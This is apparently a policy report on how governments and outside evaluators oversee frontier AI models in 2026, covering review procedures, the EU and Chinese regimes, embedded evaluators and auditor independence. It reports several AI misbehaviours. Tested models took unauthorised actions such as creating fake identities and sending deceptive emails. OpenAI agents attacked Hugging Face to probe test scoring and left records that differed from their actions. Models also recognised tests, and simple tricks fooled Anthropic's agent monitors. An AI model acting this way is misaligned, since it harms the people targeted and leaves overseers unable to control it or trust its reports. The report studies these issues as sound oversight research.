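The government was already preparing a gentler procedure. On 2 June, a week before the Fable 5 release, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

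Developers can then volunteer a covered model for government review for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

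As written, the order's test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find a model's dangers. It also warns that hackers may target the government once it holds sensitive details about many companies' models.

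The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing. The order creates no new licensing power, but it leaves existing powers under other laws in place. Ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

The threat of export controls also makes the review less voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. By then, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, on the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI had agreed to the limit but called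 the arrangement a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable.

Officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews by the 1 August deadline and presented it to leading companies on 4 August, but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents, based on people familiar with the briefing and other press reports. The framework applies to state-of-the-art closed models that present national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Several officials from across the administration run the review together. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's employees have limited access to it.

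That last rule could be valuable because it would restrict internal deployment, which outsiders rarely see. However, the framework appears to omit models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, while they cannot find out how to get it.

The government has a legitimate reason to keep the exact test questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass, and an enemy could learn from them what American officials fear most. The government could still publish the level of ability at which a model becomes "covered" and the result that would lead officials to ask for a delay, as it once published its limits on encryption.

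### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises the four layers of control that they promised to set up:

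1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating properly.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

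All four layers are inside the company or report to it, and none gives the government a say over a particular release. The Accord is voluntary and suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

The companies later accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by 31 December 2026 the companies would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. An auditor hired on schedule could therefore start work a month before any minimum standards exist. The companies also plan to establish standards together, so the auditor may check their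 conduct against rules they wrote.

The government's next step is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other senior officials. After the force's first meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it has 120 days to make recommendations to the president. The deadline is in early February 2027 if the count starts from the announcement.

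Clayton has focused on what happens after something goes wrong. He told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk (2026), and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting of incidents. As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Officials told the company to help the affected organizations repair their systems and to prevent a repeat. Mandatory reports would give officials better grounds for restricting a model already in use, but they would arrive too late to inform the decision to release it.

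### Britain tests without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or to stop a release. It relies on companies to give it access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and its influence depends on whether companies and the public take its findings seriously.

In July the institute got a more alarming result than it had with that model. Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, such as creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the number does not show how often customers would see such behaviour. It also traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, which makes them weaker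 evidence than 19 separate incidents would be.

Approved organisations were already using Mythos 5 at the time. The institute had no power to order Anthropic to withdraw the model or OpenAI to change its model. It could only change its own procedures, and it began building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its tests.

The lack of a veto may help the institute get access, because a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to testers who cannot block its release. But a company can withdraw its cooperation or release a model before the tests are over, and the institute's access is least secure when the company expects bad results.

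### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the most developed legal powers over a frontier model after its release. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

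The Commission can now start by demanding documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The Act lets it demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. A scientific panel of independent experts can also trigger an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

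If the Commission finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act these are "requests", but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. The developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

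Compared with the Fable 5 order, this procedure gives companies a published law, a role for outside experts and a court to appeal to, but it is probably slower. A dispute over documents, then an evaluation and a discussion of remedies, could easily take longer than the whole Fable 5 case, and the model might stay on sale in the meantime. The powers are so new that we can only guess how quickly they would work in an emergency.

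The Act lets the developer decide whether a model is safe to release, without requiring the Commission's approval. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also leaves this decision to the developer. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define in advance what risks it considers acceptable and may proceed only if the model stays within those limits. It must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. The AI Office can question the limits the company has set.

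Accounts of the Code differ on whether it requires outside testing, because the requirement has exceptions. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but they must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that has not signed the Code can try to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

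### China's registration before release

China's government can stop a service before the public uses it. Under rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read this broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, runs the system with its local offices. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

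Providers prepare for registration using a technical standard that sets numerical pass marks. In one test, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. A company can therefore do much of the testing itself before applying, which American developers could not do for the classified benchmark.

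The standard largely covers content, including political content the authorities forbid, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. Most of this is unrelated to the dangers in the Fable 5 dispute. A 90% pass mark may suit a test for offensive answers, where one failure does limited harm. It would be far too low for a test of whether a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, because an attacker might need only one of the 100 failures it permits.

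The rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A developer would therefore not need permission under these rules to give an unregistered model internet access and let its own engineers work with it, as OpenAI had done with unreleased models before the attack on Hugging Face.

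## What do outside evaluators see, and do their findings change anything?

China's registration rules do not cover how a company uses models internally, and outside evaluators also find this hard to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them have tested models through an interface that only lets them send requests and read the replies. Such tests can show what a model does when given a task, but they reveal little about how the company's own staff use the model, what it can reach on the company's computers or who would notice if it misbehaved. How far a decision-maker can rely on an evaluator's report therefore depends on what the company let the evaluator see.

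### From sending questions to attending meetings

An evaluator who can only send queries has "black-box" access. This access is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability, because the evaluator can get the model to use it. Proving that a model lacks the ability is much harder, because a model that fails a task may be refusing to do it, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. Developers can rule out refusal by supplying a version without trained refusals, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, but the model may still recognise the test and change its behaviour. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers can no longer reliably test how they act when they think nobody is watching.

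With "white-box" access, an evaluator can also examine the model's internals, including its weights and the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The evaluator can train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Failure after a serious attempt at retraining is better evidence that the ability is absent than failure on queries alone. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for this kind of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when audits of leading models relied mostly on queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators still often got limited access, limited information and little time. It also notes that Europe's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

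Training records let an evaluator see how a model came to behave as it does. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of mentioning in its reasoning that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can also stop writing down a bad intention without losing it, so someone who tests only the finished version may find no sign of it. Records can also reveal the developer's mistakes. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to hide what it was thinking. Anthropic disclosed this error itself, but an evaluator without the records would have to rely on the company to disclose such errors.

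Staff can tell evaluators what the documents leave out. A written policy may require someone to review every serious alarm, but the engineer who runs the system may know the reviews are weeks behind. Evaluators who attend meetings can also see whether a company makes decisions the way its policy describes. But people may watch what they say in front of an outsider or move a sensitive discussion elsewhere, so Charnock and colleagues recommend checking interviews against documents and direct tests.

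This last kind of access can inform a deployment decision in ways that no amount of model testing could. An evaluator who could read the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and interview its members could learn what the group had recommended about releasing GPT-6 Astra and check whether the company had followed its own rules.

### What METR could see inside two companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access to its models, records or staff. The first trial was in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitors missed some kinds of activity altogether, including the work of agents that other agents had started. Simple tricks also fooled the monitors reliably, even after METR had warned the monitors about them.

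METR called one of the flaws "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that working inside a company can uncover problems an outsider would miss. But the trial covered only part of one company's monitoring, and METR's account does not mention testing whether staff dealt with alarms quickly enough. The findings may also become outdated quickly, because companies change these systems all the time.

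Inside access also helps an evaluator interpret a company's figures. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure may have been accurate, but an evaluator can't tell from an average over all traffic whether the unmonitored part includes the most dangerous work.

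METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the agents behaved in that attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board, which was enough to reconstruct much of what the agents did. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

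METR and Redwood could not query the model involved, so they couldn't recreate the situation to test that explanation. They also lacked direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, which might have provided an independent check on the transcripts. That check would have been valuable because about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used methods that made the record differ from what they had done. METR and Redwood could say a good deal about the behaviour in the surviving records, but they had less basis for ruling out other behaviour.

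The amount of material also limited how much use the investigators could make of their access. Their team was too small to read a million records, so they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

Being on site did help the investigators, who could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had limitations. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to further visits so that the investigators could address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. The company cooperated but still controlled how long they stayed and what they saw.

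Deep access also creates risks for the developer. If hackers stole an evaluator's login, they might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, warns of intellectual property theft and manipulation of models. Evaluators may also learn trade secrets by accident, from an overheard conversation or a document outside their remit.

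These are good reasons to control how evaluators get access, but weaker reasons to refuse it. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in a company office exposes less over the internet than one who connects remotely. Contracts can also stop evaluators from going straight to work for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

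Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work, to remain in place continuously, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that people outside the leading companies cannot reliably check those companies' safety and security claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

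Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels for grading audits, along with deep access to non-public information and continuous monitoring, according to *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary by the research library Altiorem. The levels would help decision-makers judge how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion, because "independently audited" could describe either a week of querying the model or a year of work inside the company.

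### Four working days for Astra

Even good access is of limited value if the evaluator has little time to use it. According to a standard called AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for organisations that test AI, and several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation and includes questions about how the evaluation took place and what conflicts of interest the evaluator has.

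SecureBio's disclosure under that standard shows how far practice can fall short. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate Astra before the public release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, then got only four business days (six calendar days, including the weekend), a fifth of the time the standard says is often necessary.

A dangerous ability found in four days of testing is as valid a finding as one found in twenty. Having too little time matters most when evaluators find nothing, because a longer search might have found something. A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model and raised no concerns, even if they had to drop the tests most likely to reveal a problem.

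In 2025, the US testing body CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses, but further analysis showed that they could.

SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses bad terms may get no access at all, and the company can release the model anyway.

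Once a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators no longer need its permission. A list of METR's evaluations, which appears alongside its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, marks an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement. But outside evaluators get the weights at the same time as everyone else, so such an evaluation comes too late to inform the decision to publish them.

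AEF-1 brings short evaluations to light but can't make a company allow more time. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that asks more of the companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. Companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
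2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for removing certain sensitive information.
4. Companies should not punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
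5. Evaluators should get the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, as far as the evaluation requires, and be able to speak privately with relevant staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

The letter treats embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers, and calls for conditions like these to become enforceable. Until then, each company can decide which ones to accept.

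### What Anthropic and OpenAI have offered

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the firm access "comparable to an employee's". Accenture's evaluators are to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. Their tasks include checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic is paying for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

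As described, this comes close to the letter's fifth condition, because it would let Accenture examine how Anthropic decides on a release as well as how its models behave. But the announcement says many details are still being worked out and no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic was also in talks with METR.

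OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

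| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
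| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor training and find faults | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These are serious investigations that go well beyond queries. Apollo will get training data, monitoring records and earlier versions of models, which could help it find problems that don't show up in the finished model. But each assessor covers a narrow subject. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was smaller than METR had proposed, and thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. For now, an assessor could find that a model misbehaves without learning whether OpenAI followed its own rules in releasing it.

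The strictest limits are on contact with staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a problem managers had ignored would therefore have to let OpenAI know about the conversation.

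Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also criticised the lack of access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's employees use. Reading those messages could show what staff worried about before they knew an outsider would ask.

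Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and was one of three safety employees the company later dismissed. He said Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised far more. Both men could see how OpenAI treated evaluators, but they had just lost their jobs there, so their account of its motives calls for some caution. The published terms independently support their main complaint.

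OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they have learned informally. This answers part of the objection, because the list can grow. But assessors can only ask to speak to people they know about, and OpenAI still decides whether to agree.

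Apollo has also accepted restrictions on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that managers had switched off a monitor to speed up a test. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't prove it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but not publish the engineer's claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets it keep some true and damaging information out of a report.

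Anthropic has promised wider access than OpenAI, while OpenAI and its assessors have published more precise terms. Accenture might see much more than Apollo, or Anthropic might add limits like OpenAI's once the details are settled. OpenAI may also widen its programme. It and Transluce intend to start a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

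### How often companies respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tried to measure how often companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

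Many findings didn't call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them down to 211 adverse ones. A finding counted as adverse if it was about an identifiable model or developer and showed what might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk.

They then checked whether the company had responded publicly to each finding. They counted a response as adequate if it was a specific measure in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no adequate response.

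The 86% figure may include serious problems that companies fixed without announcing it, or whose fixes they announced without crediting the evaluator. They might have honest reasons, such as not wanting to show attackers where to look, and might also want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Public records can't show whether the real figure is close to that or to the 14% that the researchers could confirm.

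The sample may also miss some of the evaluators' successes, because an evaluator may never publish an adverse finding about a fault that the company fixes during private testing. But a company could also credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. Casper has argued for deeper access since at least 2024, and he co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The numbers are still worth considering, but it would help if researchers with other views repeated the coding, especially the judgement about which responses were proportionate.

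Some findings clearly lead to changes. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute led to stronger safeguards, and it has described weaknesses that the government testers found. Other changes are harder to attribute to outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing. METR and Redwood had investigated the attack, but OpenAI had also identified the gap in its monitoring itself, so it might have made the change without them.

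Governments did not often act when companies were silent. The Belfer Center study found a documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those involved binding action. An evaluator that finds a serious problem usually can't expect the company to respond publicly or a regulator to issue an order.

The researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. Charnock and colleagues propose similar procedures for embedded evaluators. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. The company could still reject a recommendation and release the model, but it would have to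 do so openly, so outsiders could tell whether it had fixed a problem or left it alone.

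## What makes an evaluator independent?

Even an evaluator with excellent access may hold back if criticising a developer would cost it money, future access or friends. An evaluator is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can reward or punish it for what it finds. That depends on several things:

- **Choice:** who picks the evaluator?
- **Payment:** who pays for the work, and does any of the money depend on the findings?
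- **Termination:** who can end the contract or cut off access?
- **Publication:** who decides what the public gets to read?
- **Ties:** do the evaluator or its staff have other business with the developer, own its shares, have close friends there or hope to work there?

An evaluator can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. For example, a charity that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish.

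Independence can also conflict with expertise and access. A retired judge with no links to AI would be independent but might not notice that a model had memorised the answers to a test. The people who would notice have often worked at AI companies or alongside their staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so an evaluator can't easily replace everyone who has such a connection. Access causes a different problem, because an evaluator with more access has more to lose if the developer withdraws it.

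### The cost of an adverse report

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator, and renewing the contract would bring the evaluator another $10 million in fees. The evaluator thinks it has a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report but only a 60% chance after an adverse one. An adverse report would therefore reduce its expected future fees from $9 million to $6 million. Even if the developer makes no threats, an evaluator has this incentive to report favourably if it believes that clients prefer good news.

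Some arrangements that sound independent leave the whole loss in place.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from an adverse report | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, pays and renews | $3 million | The developer can also pick a lenient evaluator at the start |
| Developer pays a fixed fee in advance | $3 million | The current fee is safe, but the next contract is not |
| A shared fund pays, but the developer chooses | $3 million | The evaluator still needs the developer to pick it again |
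| Developer chooses for one term, with no renewal | None from fees | The evaluator may hope for other business or jobs |
| An outside body chooses and pays | None, if the developer can't influence the choice | The evaluator may try to please the outside body |

Protecting an evaluator from losing fees when it reports a fault doesn't give it a reason to work hard, since it could collect its fee and test very little. A second team that re-checks some of the work can give it one. If hiding a fault protects $3 million in expected fees, but getting caught would cost the evaluator $15 million in work from all its clients, reporting the fault is more profitable once the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

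### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic is doing so because the work is urgent, but thinks that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in a policy framework in June.

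Accenture's larger conflict of interest would remain even if a government paid for the whole evaluation. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, they could damage a product that their colleagues were selling.

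Based on the published facts, the arrangement does not meet the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict of interest.

Accenture has some protection against pressure, because it has many other clients and Anthropic would be reluctant to lose such a large customer. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, so Accenture could keep the evaluators' pay and promotion separate from sales of Claude. Publishing a rule that requires this separation would make the arrangement more credible, though Accenture's senior management would still profit from both the evaluation and the sales.

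### METR's reliance on access

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it would lose no fees if it lost a contract with Anthropic. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

METR could lose access to the AI companies' models. It has disclosed that working with unreleased models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing, gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs "required skills and potential bias" when it assigns people.

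These ties became more important in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. The update also said that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but any embedded evaluator depends operationally on its host to some degree. METR's six people work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

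In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see, which is a sensible way to limit the damage from secrecy. The review assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, and METR saw a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed before publication. Readers can't check that evidence, but they can at least tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

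David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) says flatly that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under a comparable rule.

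The point about access is right, and METR can't fix the problem without help from Anthropic or a legislator. The point about personal ties is strong too, but METR could respond by keeping the people involved off the relevant projects. Disqualifying the whole organisation would shrink an already small field of evaluators.

The writer Kevin Bass claims that METR's funding ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz has said that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. Even if Bass is right about the money, he would also need to show that METR expects to lose it by criticising Anthropic. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, which is some evidence against that, although outsiders can't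 know whether it left anything out. Donors' investments are still worth disclosing, because a donor who could lose billions from a damaging report has a stake in the result.

### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need fees from developers, but ministers can influence its budget, leadership and priorities. A government that wants investment from AI companies may prefer reassuring reports, and one in a dispute with a company may prefer alarming ones.

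CAISI belongs to the department whose head restricted Fable 5, and the department did not explain to Congress what CAISI had found. This does not show that anyone pressured CAISI's researchers. But outsiders could more easily rule out pressure if the researchers could publish their technical findings, with dangerous details removed, without permission from the official who acts on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute has to stay on good terms with both the government that funds it and the developers that give it access.

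### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to change how auditors got work and were paid, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

From 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential needed an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards that people often recommend for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

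In practice, factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a thorough audit of a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

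1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
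4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check factories under those rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% were over it. The auditors' particulate readings were also suspiciously clustered, with 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

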